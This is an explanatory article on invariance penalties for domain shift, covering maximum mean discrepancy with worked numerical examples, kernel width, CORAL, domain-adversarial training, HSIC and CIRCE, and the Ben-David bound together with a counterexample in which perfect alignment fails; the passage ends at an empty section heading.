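# Domain-invariant representations, MMD penalties and invariant risk minimisation: when invariance helps and when it hurts robustness

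## Domains, representations and the ways data can shift

Invariance penalties are terms added to a machine-learning model's training objective to favour patterns that hold in every source of training data over patterns peculiar to one hospital, website or camera. The methods differ in what they try to hold constant across sources: the distribution of the model's internal features, that distribution within each class, or the relation between the features and the label. All of them aim to make the model work on data from new sources, but each can also remove information the model needs.

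A screening programme in Thailand shows how much data sources can differ. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness if doctors miss it early. Google Health built a model that estimates the probability of disease from a photograph of the retina. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied its use in 11 Thai clinics, where nurses took the photographs. Beede (2020) reports in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that lighting varied between clinics, and some images came out blurred or dark. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, use this as their running example and add variation from worn cameras and from inconsistent use of the eye drops that widen the pupil.

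Wang and Veitch rightly call their version of the case idealised. In the clinics, the main problem was that the model rejected poor photographs, not that it misread them. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) measured 94.7% accuracy on sight-threatening disease, about the same as retina specialists, among 7,651 patients screened at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020.

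Data does vary between sources. Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, examined 19,408 photographs from the Thai national programme. About 43% of those from a 2-megapixel camera were too poor to grade, against 6% from a 12-megapixel one. On gradable photographs, the model detected between 89.7% and 98.7% of cases, depending on the camera. Some of that spread may be noise, since the lowest figure has a 95% interval from 76% to 97%, and the cameras photographed different mixes of patients.

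### Domains, representations and ordinary training

Each clinic in this story is a domain. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets, define a domain as a fixed probability distribution over examples, where an example is an input X with its label Y. In one of their datasets the domains are 323 wildlife cameras, and in another they are five hospitals. The domain variable E records which source an example came from. (Some papers say "environment" instead.)

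A domain differs from a nuisance factor, written Z, which is an aspect of how the input arose that should not affect the prediction. Developers nearly always know the domain, such as which clinic sent a photograph, but hardly ever know the nuisance factor, such as how bright the room was. They therefore apply the penalties using E and hope to remove the influence of Z.

A neural network first turns the input into a list of numbers, its representation φ(X), and a final predictor w turns those numbers into an answer, w(φ(X)). The loss measures how wrong that answer is, for instance by the squared difference from the true label. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the φ and w with the lowest average loss on the pooled data. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) writes the objective for K domains as

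(1/K) × (average loss in domain 1 + … + average loss in domain K).

This version gives every domain equal weight. If a developer instead pools all the examples, a hospital with ten times as many patients gets ten times the weight.

ERM uses any feature that lowers the loss, including features that may not predict the label elsewhere. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes models for detecting melanoma in photographs of skin. Clinicians draw ink marks beside moles that worry them, and the marks appear in the photographs. A model can lower its loss by learning to associate ink with cancer, but it then fails at a hospital where the staff mark moles by different rules. The ink is a spurious feature, meaning that its association with the label in training comes only from a non-causal link, which can change elsewhere.

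Wang and Veitch imagine something similar for the retinal photographs. If staff leave the room light on more often for patients with poor eyesight, brightness will predict disease, but only in clinics with that habit. The habit is hypothetical, but in the data that Srinivasan and colleagues collected, people whose photographs were too poor in quality to grade did have worse eyesight than the rest. They were also older, with an average age of 66 compared with 58.

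### Whether the target is visible during training

Two research problems share most of these methods but differ in what data the developer has. In domain adaptation, the developer has some data from the target domain, the setting where the model will be used. This data is usually unlabelled. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Wilson and Cook, 2018) defines the unsupervised version as training on labelled source data together with unlabelled target data. This approach is attractive because labelling can be slow. The survey cites a set of street photographs in which outlining the objects took about an hour and a half per image, while taking the photographs required very little effort.

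In domain generalisation, the developer trains a model on several labelled domains and deploys it in another that was unseen during training. Koh and colleagues, for example, train a tumour detector on slides from some hospitals and test it on slides from a different hospital. Sometimes the developer has no alternative, because privacy rules can prevent retraining on data from the new hospital's patients, as Butler and colleagues point out.

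In adaptation, the penalty compares the source with the actual target, whereas in generalisation it can only compare the training domains with one another. No amount of data from the training hospitals can show whether the features will also stay constant in a new hospital, so this has to be assumed.

### Covariate shift, label shift and changes in P(Y given X)

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, as P(X) × P(Y given X) or as P(Y) × P(X given Y). Shifts are usually named for which of these factors changes.

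Under covariate shift, P(X) changes between domains while P(Y given X) stays fixed. For example, a dog-breed recogniser trained on summer photographs might be used on winter ones. More of the winter photographs contain snow, but the correct breed label for any given picture stays the same.

Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X given Y) stays fixed. For example, flu is more common in winter but produces the same symptoms all year. Suppose a quick test comes back positive for 90% of people with flu and 10% of people without it. In a summer clinic where 10% of coughing patients have flu, a positive result means flu half the time. In a winter clinic where 50% have it, a positive result means flu 90% of the time. A model trained on the summer clinic's data will therefore underestimate the probability of flu after a positive result in winter, although the test itself has not changed.

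Finally, P(Y given X) can change because the meaning of the label changes. One person may welcome a newsletter that another considers spam, even though the text is identical. In medicine, Butler and colleagues mention the revised definition of sepsis, which moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure, so the same patient record could carry a different label afterwards.

Papers use the terms for these shifts differently. Butler and colleagues and *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) both reserve "concept shift" for a change in P(Y given X) while P(X) stays the same. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, use it for any change in P(Y given X), and add "conditional shift" for a change in P(X given Y), such as a tumour that looks different on another scanner. They also list scanner differences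 under covariate shift, and both labels can be correct. If both scanners produce images clear enough that the diagnosis is never in doubt, P(X) and P(X given Y) change but P(Y given X) does not. If one scanner is so blurry that it hides small lesions, P(Y given X) can change too.

So knowing the statistical type of a shift is not enough to identify its cause. Butler and colleagues open with an invented example in which a sepsis model fails after it is moved to a second hospital. Investigators see that the input distribution has changed and reweight the training data, the textbook remedy for covariate shift, but this barely helps. The model fails because the second hospital uses different monitors, and the solution is to calibrate them.

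### Causal diagrams

To record causes as well as statistics, researchers draw diagrams with arrows. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value, with everything else held still, would change the probabilities of B. For the melanoma model the main arrows are

disease → skin appearance → image,

skin appearance → ink marks → image,

domain → ink marks.

The first chain is the medical signal. The last arrow means that marking habits depend on the hospital, which is the source of the trouble.

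Two variables can be associated because they share a common cause, even if neither causes the other. Ice-cream sales and drownings rise together because people buy more ice cream and swim more in hot weather, and the association disappears among days of equal temperature. In Wang and Veitch's account of domain shift, an unobserved common cause links the nuisance factor to the label, and the distribution of that cause varies from domain to domain.

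The other way is selection, where a case's entry into the dataset depends on the variables in question. Suppose an eye hospital admits only people with severe diabetes or a recent eye injury. The two may be unrelated in the town's population. But every patient in the hospital without severe diabetes has an injury, so a model trained on these patients will learn that the two are negatively associated. A hospital with a different admission policy would produce a different association.

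### The general recipe and three kinds of invariance

Nearly all the methods add a penalty to ordinary training:

minimise  loss + λ × penalty.

The loss is the ERM loss from above. The penalty measures how far the model is from a chosen kind of invariance, and is zero when that invariance holds exactly. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the loss, so λ = 0 gives back ERM. In domain adaptation, *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) uses a distance between the source and target distributions of φ(X) as the penalty. A common choice of distance is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is computed from samples with a kernel.

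Developers usually fill the slot with one of three statements of statistical independence. In these statements, ⊥ means "is independent of" and | means "given".

- Marginal invariance, φ(X) ⊥ E: the features have the same distribution in every domain.
- Conditional invariance, φ(X) ⊥ E | Y: the features have the same distribution in every domain within each class, so that diseased eyes look alike across clinics and so do healthy ones.
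- Predictor invariance, Y ⊥ E | φ(X): the same feature values imply the same probability of disease in every domain.

All three are conditions on observable data, so they are weaker than counterfactual invariance, which is the property one would really want. Under counterfactual invariance, the features of a given photograph would not have changed if the room had been brighter.

They are also easy to satisfy in a useless way. Take a representation that ignores its input and returns the number 7 for every photograph. In every clinic φ(X) equals 7 with probability one, among the sick and among the healthy, so marginal and conditional invariance hold perfectly and both penalties are exactly zero. The best predictor on top of it gives everyone the same answer. Ophthalmologists found no retinopathy in 82% of the gradable photographs that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, so on those a constant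 model that always answers "healthy" would be right 82% of the time and would never find a patient. (Predictor invariance is a little harder to fool. With constant features it reduces to Y ⊥ E, which fails as soon as clinics differ in how common the disease is.)

Invariance alone does not make a representation useful, so the loss term must keep the features informative. Wang and Veitch seek the representation that best predicts Y among those that satisfy the invariance constraint. *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (2021) stresses that even a low training loss combined with an invariance penalty does not guarantee good predictions in an unseen domain.

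Requiring all three conditions at once is not a safe choice either. The flu test result, used as a one-number representation, satisfies conditional invariance because the test behaves identically within each class at both clinics. But it breaks marginal invariance, since 18% of summer patients test positive against 50% of winter patients. It also breaks predictor invariance, since a positive result means flu 50% of the time in the summer clinic and 90% in the winter clinic.

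This is no accident of the numbers. Nisarg Shah, in course slides on fairness, works through the same conditions with a demographic group in place of the domain and a classifier's output in place of φ(X). For a label with two classes, marginal and conditional invariance together imply, for every feature value c and every domain e,

[P(c | Y=0) − P(c | Y=1)] × [P(Y=0 | e) − P(Y=0)] = 0.

One of the brackets has to be zero, so either the features carry no information about the label or the disease is equally common in every domain. No representation can satisfy both marginal and predictor invariance when disease rates differ, because if P(φ(X)) and P(Y given φ(X)) are the same in every domain, then so is P(Y). Conditional and predictor invariance can both hold when disease rates differ, but only if the features identify the class without error.

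Marginal invariance and predictor invariance can conflict even when disease rates are equal. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) considers pure covariate shift, where only P(X) changes between domains. The untouched input, φ(X) = X, then satisfies predictor invariance but fails marginal invariance, because P(X) differs. A penalty on differences in the marginal distribution would therefore push the model away from a representation that was already fine.

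## Maximum mean discrepancy as a training penalty

To penalise violations of marginal invariance, a developer has to measure how much the features from two clinics differ, using only the few dozen photographs from each that fit into one training step. MMD suits this task because it can be estimated from samples alone. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues developed it in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012) to test whether two samples come from the same distribution, for example to check whether biologists can pool measurements of the same tissue from two laboratories.

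### From test functions to a formula

Take any function f that assigns a number to each example. Average it over domain P, average it over domain Q, and subtract. If the two distributions are identical, the difference is zero whatever f is. If they differ, some f will show it. MMD is the largest difference that any function in a chosen class F can produce:

MMD(P, Q) = max over f in F of [average of f under P − average of f under Q].

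(Strictly this is a supremum, since the largest value may only be approached.)

The class of functions has to be rich enough to detect real differences between distributions. But if it contains every continuous function, it is useless on finite samples, because some function in it will be high on all the points of one sample and low on all the points of the other, even when both come from the same distribution. Gretton and colleagues therefore use functions built from a kernel and cap their norm.

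A kernel k(a, b) is a similarity score for two points. It has to be symmetric and positive definite, which guarantees that it equals an inner product ⟨ψ(a), ψ(b)⟩ for some map ψ into a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. (Papers usually call this map φ, which would clash with the representation φ(X).) The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. The functions that go with the kernel form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, in which f(x) = ⟨f, ψ(x)⟩, and F is the unit ball of that space: all functions with norm at most 1. For a Gaussian kernel, a steep or wiggly function has a large norm, so the cap keeps f smooth.

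This choice removes the need to search for the best f. The average of f under P equals ⟨f, μ_P⟩, where μ_P is the average of ψ(x) over the domain, known as its mean embedding. The difference in averages is then ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩. Among all f of length at most 1, the one pointing in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q makes this largest, and the maximum is the length of that vector:

MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.

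Squaring and multiplying out leaves only kernel values, so nobody ever has to compute ψ:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The first two terms measure how similar points are within each domain, and the third measures how similar they are across domains.

Gretton and colleagues call the maximising f the witness function. Its value at a point t is proportional to the average similarity of t to points from P, minus its average similarity to points from Q. They plot it for a Gaussian P and a Laplace Q with the same mean and variance. The witness is negative at the centre and in the tails, where Q has more mass, and positive in between.

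Some kernels would not detect that difference. With the inner product as the kernel, ψ(x) is x, so MMD compares only the means. A polynomial kernel of degree two cannot separate distributions that share a mean and variance but differ in tail weight. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings, so that MMD is zero only when P = Q. Gaussian kernels are characteristic at any width, but this property concerns the full distributions, and when MMD is estimated from a small sample, the width matters a great deal.

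### Two estimators and a worked example

With m features x₁, …, x_m from one domain and n features y₁, …, y_n from the other, the biased estimate replaces each expectation by an average over all pairs:

(1/m²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums include each point paired with itself. These pairs always have similarity 1 under a Gaussian kernel, so they push the estimate up. The unbiased estimate leaves them out and divides by m(m − 1) and n(n − 1). It is right on average, but it can be negative on a particular sample, which a squared distance never is.

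Suppose the first clinic gives feature values 0 and 1, the second gives 2 and 3, and the kernel is Gaussian with width 1. Points one unit apart have similarity exp(−0.5) = 0.607, which falls to 0.135 at two units and 0.011 at three.

Within each clinic, the average kernel value over all four pairs is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803. Across clinics it is (0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135)/4 = 0.222. The biased estimate is 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222 = 1.16. The unbiased estimate leaves out the self-pairs, which lowers each within-clinic average to 0.607 and gives 0.77.

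Multiplying every feature by 0.1 gives 0 and 0.1 for one clinic and 0.2 and 0.3 for the other. The biased estimate falls to 0.039, about a thirtieth of its previous value, but the clinics are as easy to tell apart as before, because a threshold at 0.15 still separates them perfectly.

### Kernel width and shrinking features

A neural network can exploit this during training. If the encoder scales its features down by a factor of ten and the final predictor scales its weights up by the same factor, the predictions and the loss stay the same, but the penalty almost vanishes. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022), a survey, raises a related problem: minimising MMD can change the scale of the features, and regression tasks are fragile to such changes.

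Shrinking the features tenfold has the same effect as widening the kernel tenfold, because the formula depends only on the ratio of distance to width. The table gives the squared MMD for the same four points at different kernel widths.

| Features | Kernel width | Biased | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 against 2, 3 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0, 1 against 2, 3 | 1 | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| 0, 1 against 2, 3 | 10 | 0.039 | 0.034 |
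| 0, 1 against 2, 3 | 1.5 (median distance) | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0, 0.1 against 0.2, 0.3 | 0.15 (median distance) | 0.92 | 0.72 |

If the kernel is very narrow, no two points count as similar, so the unbiased estimate is zero and the biased one is 1/m + 1/n (here 1.00) wherever the points lie. If the kernel is very wide, all points count as similar and both estimates approach zero. Gretton and colleagues compromise by setting σ to the median distance between points in the combined sample. They present this as a heuristic and call the best choice of width an open research question.

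As the last two rows show, the median rule also removes the reward for shrinking the features, provided the program recomputes the median as they change. If the developer computes it only once, before training, shrinking the features can still lower the penalty. The same is true in principle of *HaloFlow II* (2026), which estimates the masses of the dark-matter halos around galaxies and fixes the width at 1.0 in all its experiments. *Contrastively Smoothed Class Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) scales each feature vector to unit length before applying the kernel. Uniform shrinking then has no effect, although the vectors can still crowd into a narrow range of directions.

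A single width may still miss some differences, so many developers use several. A sum of Gaussian kernels is itself a kernel, and it responds to differences at every scale in the mixture. *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts driving models from one city to another using the sum of three kernels, with widths of half, one and two times the median distance in the current minibatch. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2015) uses 33 kernels, the widest 256 times as wide as the narrowest. It also learns the weight of each kernel, choosing the mixture with the largest squared MMD relative to the variance of its estimate. Training therefore alternates between adjusting the kernel weights to make the difference between the domains easier to detect and adjusting the features to reduce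 that difference.

### One training step

Suppose a developer is training the retinal model on photographs from three clinics. A single step goes like this:

1. Draw a minibatch of 32 labelled photographs from each clinic.
2. Run all 96 through the encoder to get their features φ(x).
3. Apply the final predictor w and compute the average loss.
4. Compute the squared MMD for each pair of clinics (first and second, first and third, second and third) and average the three.
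5. Add λ times that average to the loss, compute the gradient, and update the weights.

The gradient of the loss updates both the predictor and the encoder, while that of the penalty updates only the encoder, because the penalty does not depend on w. In domain adaptation, steps 2 and 4 use the unlabelled photographs from the target clinic, but step 3 does not.

For a single feature, the penalty's gradient combines two forces. The cross-domain term pulls it towards points from the other clinic, while the within-domain term pushes it away from its own neighbours. In the example with width 1, the point at 1 has a gradient of −0.74, so gradient descent moves it up towards the second clinic's points at 2 and 3. The point at 0 has a gradient of +0.15 and moves down, away from them. It is too far from the other clinic to feel much pull, and the push from its neighbour at 1 wins. With the median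 width of 1.5, its gradient becomes −0.10 and it moves the right way. (In a real network the points cannot move independently, because all of them pass through the same encoder weights.)

Two batches of 32 examples, one from each domain, contain 2,016 distinct pairs, and comparing them all takes little time compared with running a large network on the 64 images. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, so Gretton and colleagues also give an estimate for which it grows only linearly. This estimate splits the data into groups of two points from each domain and compares points only within a group, so the same 64 images form 16 groups and require 64 kernel values. It is noisier than the full estimate, but Long and colleagues used it, partly because it splits easily into minibatches.

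Comparing every pair of domains is harder when there are many domains. Five hospitals make 10 pairs, but the 323 wildlife cameras in the WILDS benchmark would make 52,003. *Domain-invariant Mixed-domain Semi-supervised Medical Image Segmentation with Clustered Maximum Mean Discrepancy Alignment* (2026) instead compares each cluster of images with a single anchor cluster of labelled ones. In *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022) need only one comparison per step, however many domains there are. They draw a batch from every domain, split each batch at a random point, and pool the first parts into one mixture and the second parts into another. One mixture might hold 28 photographs from clinic A and 6 from clinic B, and the other 4 and 26. If the features depend on the clinic, they will differ between the two mixtures.

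This is a gentler penalty than comparing pure domains, and it worked much better on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other kinds of picture. Accuracy on unseen domains was 23.4% with the pairwise MMD penalty and 38.9% with the mixed batches. ERM still scored higher, at 40.6%, so mixing the batches undid most of the harm caused by the pairwise penalty.

Small batches also make the penalty noisy, and the biased estimate adds a systematic error. Suppose two domains already have identical feature distributions, and let κ be the average similarity of two independent features. With n examples from each domain, the biased estimate of squared MMD then averages 2(1 − κ)/n instead of zero. For κ = 0.5 and n = 32, that is about 0.03. With a fixed kernel width, the encoder can reduce this error only by raising κ, which means making the features more similar. The unbiased estimate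 creates no such pressure on average. An estimate's name may not show which version was used. Cui and colleagues call theirs a U-statistic, the usual term for the unbiased version, but their printed formula includes the self-pairs that cause the bias.

### From 2014 to present use

Before researchers used MMD in deep networks, they used it to align data, mostly in methods that learned features without labels. *Domain Adaptive Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) added the penalty to the supervised training of a network with only two layers, so that the same features had to serve the classifier and match across domains.

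Later that year Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Domain Confusion*, applied the idea to AlexNet, a much deeper image classifier already trained on a large photo collection. They added a narrow layer near the top and placed the penalty there. As written, their formula is the difference between the average feature vectors of the two domains, which is MMD with a plain inner-product kernel. They also used MMD to choose the layer's position and width, picking 256 units from a range of 64 to 4,096. That was not the best width on the test data, but it avoided the poor results at both extremes. They set λ to 0.25 and warned that too high a value gives a degenerate representation, with all points too close together.

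They tested on Office-31, which contains images of 31 kinds of office object from Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Training on labelled Amazon images and unlabelled webcam images, they reached 59.4% accuracy on the webcam images, against 52.2% for the best earlier method in their comparison. Much of that gain probably did not come from MMD. When Long and colleagues repeated the comparison with more of the training images, AlexNet with ordinary fine-tuning scored 61.6% on the same task and deep domain confusion scored 61.8%.

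Long and colleagues argued that one layer and one kernel were too few. They penalised the top three layers of AlexNet using the family of kernels described above, which raised accuracy to 68.5%. Averaged over all six pairings of the Office-31 domains, the gain was smaller, from 70.1% for fine-tuning to 72.9%. Penalising several layers with a single kernel gave an average of 71.5%, and penalising a single layer with several kernels gave 71.1% or 71.3%, depending on the layer, so the two changes seem to have helped about equally. They also found that two domains were easier to tell apart from AlexNet's features than from the raw inputs, so training a network to separate classes can evidently make it better at separating domains too.

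More than a decade later, the penalty has hardly changed. *HaloFlow II* uses it to align features from two cosmological simulations with those from a third. Cui and colleagues apply it inside vision-language models that use camera images and text to predict a car's path over the next three seconds. In one test, they train on data from Boston and adapt to unlabelled images from Singapore.

When Cui and colleagues trained one of these models with MMD alone and no driving loss, the difference in error between the two cities shrank to 1.6 metres, from 3.3 metres with ordinary fine-tuning. But the average error in the predicted path rose from 4.3 to 9.7 metres, so the model had become similarly bad in both cities. Adding MMD to ordinary fine-tuning also raised the path error slightly, by 1 to 3 centimetres, in all six combinations of model and dataset. They did better by applying the penalty only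 in layers where swapping in image features from the other city changed the predicted path most, and fine-tuning or freezing the rest. This beat the next-best adaptation method by only 1.5 to 13 centimetres.

MMD is also used outside domain shift. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) uses an MMD penalty in self-supervised learning, where a model learns from unlabelled images, to make the length of each feature vector independent of its direction. The penalty increased independence, but accuracy was higher without it.

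### CORAL and adversarial domain classifiers

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariances instead of whole distributions. As *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) gives it, the penalty for features with d dimensions is

(1/4d²) × ‖C_S − C_T‖²,

where C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the source and target features, and the norm squares every entry of the difference and adds them up. There is no kernel and no width to choose. However, the samples {0, 1} and {2, 3} have the same variance, so this penalty is exactly zero for them even though they do not overlap. Some implementations add the squared difference in means, which is 4 in this example. Even then CORAL cannot distinguish a Gaussian from a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, as a Gaussian-kernel MMD can. Shrinking works on CORAL too. Multiplying all features by 0.1 divides the squared difference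 in means by 100 and the squared difference in covariances by 10,000.

Domain-adversarial training, usually called DANN after the domain-adversarial neural network, replaces the fixed MMD formula with a second classifier. This domain discriminator is trained to predict from φ(X) which domain an example came from, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. *Transferability in Deep Learning* describes a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator that lets both train in one pass. The layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass, so the same update trains the discriminator to predict the domain and the encoder to make the domain harder to predict.

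The discriminator plays the same role as MMD's witness function because both take different values on the two domains. MMD's best witness function has a closed formula, whereas DANN must train its discriminator and keep updating it as the features change. A neural discriminator can detect patterns that a kernel of the wrong width would miss, and it can offset a uniform shrinking of the features by scaling up its weights. But if it is too small or undertrained, it will fail to identify the domain even when the features still reveal it, and the encoder will appear to have removed the domain information.

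Some developers combine an MMD penalty with adversarial training. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026), on machinery fault detection, uses both a domain discriminator and a Gaussian-kernel MMD, on the grounds that adversarial training aligns the domains overall but may miss finer statistical differences. Both terms act on the marginal distribution of the features, so neither takes class into account.

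### Continuous variables: binning, HSIC and CIRCE

All these penalties compare groups, which works when the variable is categorical, such as clinic or camera. Continuous variables have no natural groups. Examples are brightness, a patient's age and the length of a language model's response that a reward model scores. The simplest remedy is to divide the variable's range into bins and treat each bin as a domain.

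The number of bins is a compromise. With two brightness bins, the features can vary with brightness inside each bin without increasing the penalty. With eight, a batch of 64 photographs leaves about 8 in each bin, and the upward error of the biased estimate in the earlier calculation rises from 0.03 to about 0.125. Binning also discards the order of the brightness levels, because a pairwise penalty treats the darkest and brightest bins the same as two neighbouring ones.

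The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) needs no bins. Gretton and colleagues derive it as a squared MMD between two joint distributions: the actual distribution of pairs (φ(X), Z), where Z is a measured nuisance factor such as brightness, and the distribution those pairs would have if φ(X) and Z were independent. The kernel for a pair is the product of a kernel on features and a kernel on Z. From m examples, the estimate is

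(1/m²) × trace(K H L H),

where K holds the similarity of every two examples in their features, L holds their similarity in brightness, and H = I − (1/m) × (a matrix of ones) subtracts averages. The result is large when photographs of similar brightness also tend to have similar features. With characteristic kernels, the population value is zero only if the two are independent.

HSIC includes the two-domain penalty as a special case. It is exactly one-sixteenth of the biased squared MMD when the clinics are coded as 0 and 1, the kernel on those codes is their product, and each clinic contributes the same number of samples. For the four points in the worked example, HSIC is 0.073.

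Conditional invariance is harder to estimate when the label Y is continuous, because almost no two examples share the same label. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and colleagues, 2022) explains that conditioning on Y splits up the data, and a minibatch is often too small to split this way. Some earlier methods dealt with this by regressing the features on Y, but the features change at every training step, so these methods have to refit the regression on each minibatch.

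Their alternative, the conditional independence regression covariance (CIRCE), moves the regression to before training. Suppose Y is a continuous score for the severity of retinopathy, and photographs of sicker patients tend to be brighter. Using a held-out dataset, the developer first fits a regression that predicts a kernel embedding of brightness from severity. Neither quantity involves the encoder, so one fit is enough. The residual is the part of brightness that severity does not explain. During training, the penalty then averages, over pairs of photographs in the minibatch,

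(similarity of features) × (similarity of severity) × (inner product of brightness residuals).

Features may vary with brightness to the extent that severity accounts for it, but any further dependence raises the penalty. If the kernels are rich enough, the penalty's population value is zero exactly when φ(X) ⊥ Z | Y. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the first regression, which can need a lot of data. Even in a favourable case that Pogodin and colleagues analyse, the bound on its error shrinks as the inverse fourth root of the number of held-out examples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples.

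## Making features look the same in every domain

MMD, CORAL and domain-adversarial training all push a model towards marginal invariance. But a model could produce identical feature distributions in two clinics and still misdiagnose most patients in one of them, so alignment alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. Most researchers connect the two with an argument from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), which bounds a classifier's error in an unlabelled target domain.

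### The Ben-David bound

For every classifier h in a class H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + discrepancy + λ*.

Error here means the probability of a wrong answer. The last term, λ*, is the best joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. It depends on the two domains and on H, and measuring it requires labels from the target. It is unrelated to the penalty coefficient λ, which the developer chooses.

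Any two classifiers in H give different answers on some share of the source examples and some share of the target examples. The discrepancy is the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs in H (half the HΔH-divergence in the original notation). Computing it requires no labels.

Ben-David and colleagues start from a simpler distance, total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to the same set of inputs. They drop it because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples, and because it includes differences that no classifier in H can detect. They also show how to compute a closely related divergence using a domain classifier like DANN's discriminator, where lower classifier error means a larger divergence.

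The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that reaches λ*.

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h*, plus the share of target examples on which h and h* disagree.
2. That share is at most the share of source examples on which they disagree, plus the discrepancy.
3. If h and h* disagree on a source example with two possible labels, one of them is wrong, so the source share is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

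Adding these up gives the source error of h, the discrepancy, and the two errors of h*, which together make λ*.

With finite samples the bound has a fourth term, because the developer has to estimate the discrepancy. This term depends on the VC dimension of H, a measure of the class's flexibility. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled examples from each domain, the term is 0.68 at 95% confidence, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing. Large neural networks have much higher VC dimensions, so the bound is a useful guide to what matters but not a useful numerical guarantee.

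### The hidden premise

The case for alignment applies the bound to predictors that see only φ(X):

- Training on source labels makes the source error small.
- The invariance penalty makes the discrepancy between the two feature distributions small.
- Some predictor on φ(X) does well in both domains, so λ* is small.
- Therefore the target error is small.

A developer can check the first two premises during training, but not the third. An ophthalmologist can read photographs from either clinic, so a good joint classifier of the photographs, X, exists. But the argument needs a good joint classifier of the features, φ(X), which keep changing while the penalty acts on them. It therefore rests on an unstated assumption that aligning the features leaves λ* small.

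*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* proves that this step can never lower λ*. Fixing φ limits the available classifiers to those that apply a final predictor to φ(X), which are a subset of all the classifiers the network could have represented. The best joint error within a subset is never lower than the best overall. For the same reason, the discrepancy can never be higher. Alignment therefore reduces the discrepancy, which the developer can see, but may also increase λ* without the developer seeing it.

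With perfect alignment, the discrepancy is zero and the bound becomes target error ≤ source error + λ*. But λ* is by definition the lowest possible sum of the two errors, so the target error is also at least λ* minus the source error. Together,

λ* − source error ≤ target error ≤ λ* + source error.

If training achieves both of its objectives, with perfectly aligned features and a source error of 1%, the target error is within one percentage point of λ*, the term that training ignores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that no amount of marginal alignment helps if the best shared classifier is bad.

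### A perfect alignment that fails

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which alignment raises λ* from 0 to its worst possible value. Each input is a single number, x. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 when x is above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 when x is below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 only when x is between −1/2 and 3/2 is always correct in both domains, so λ* = 0 on the raw inputs.

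Now take the representation

φ(x) = x + 1 if x ≤ 0,  and  φ(x) = x − 1 if x > 0.

It moves the source up by one and the target down by one, so both end up uniform between 0 and 1. The alignment is perfect, and MMD is zero with any kernel. But in the source the label is now 1 when φ(x) is above 1/2, and in the target it is 1 when φ(x) is below 1/2. At every feature value the two domains require opposite answers, so any classifier is right in one and wrong in the other. For every classifier on these features,

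source error + target error = 1.

A classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target example.

The encoder could instead learn a map that flips the target domain as well as shifting it, with φ(x) = 2 − x for x > 0. The features would still be uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains, but the labels would now agree.

| | Source label is 1 when | Target label is 1 when | λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
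| Raw input x | x > −1/2 | x < 3/2 | 0 |
| Target moved down by one | φ(x) > 1/2 | φ(x) < 1/2 | 1 |
| Target flipped and moved | φ(x) > 1/2 | φ(x) > 1/2 | 0 |

Both maps have zero penalty and allow zero source error, so the training objective cannot distinguish them, however large λ is.

### Unequal label frequencies

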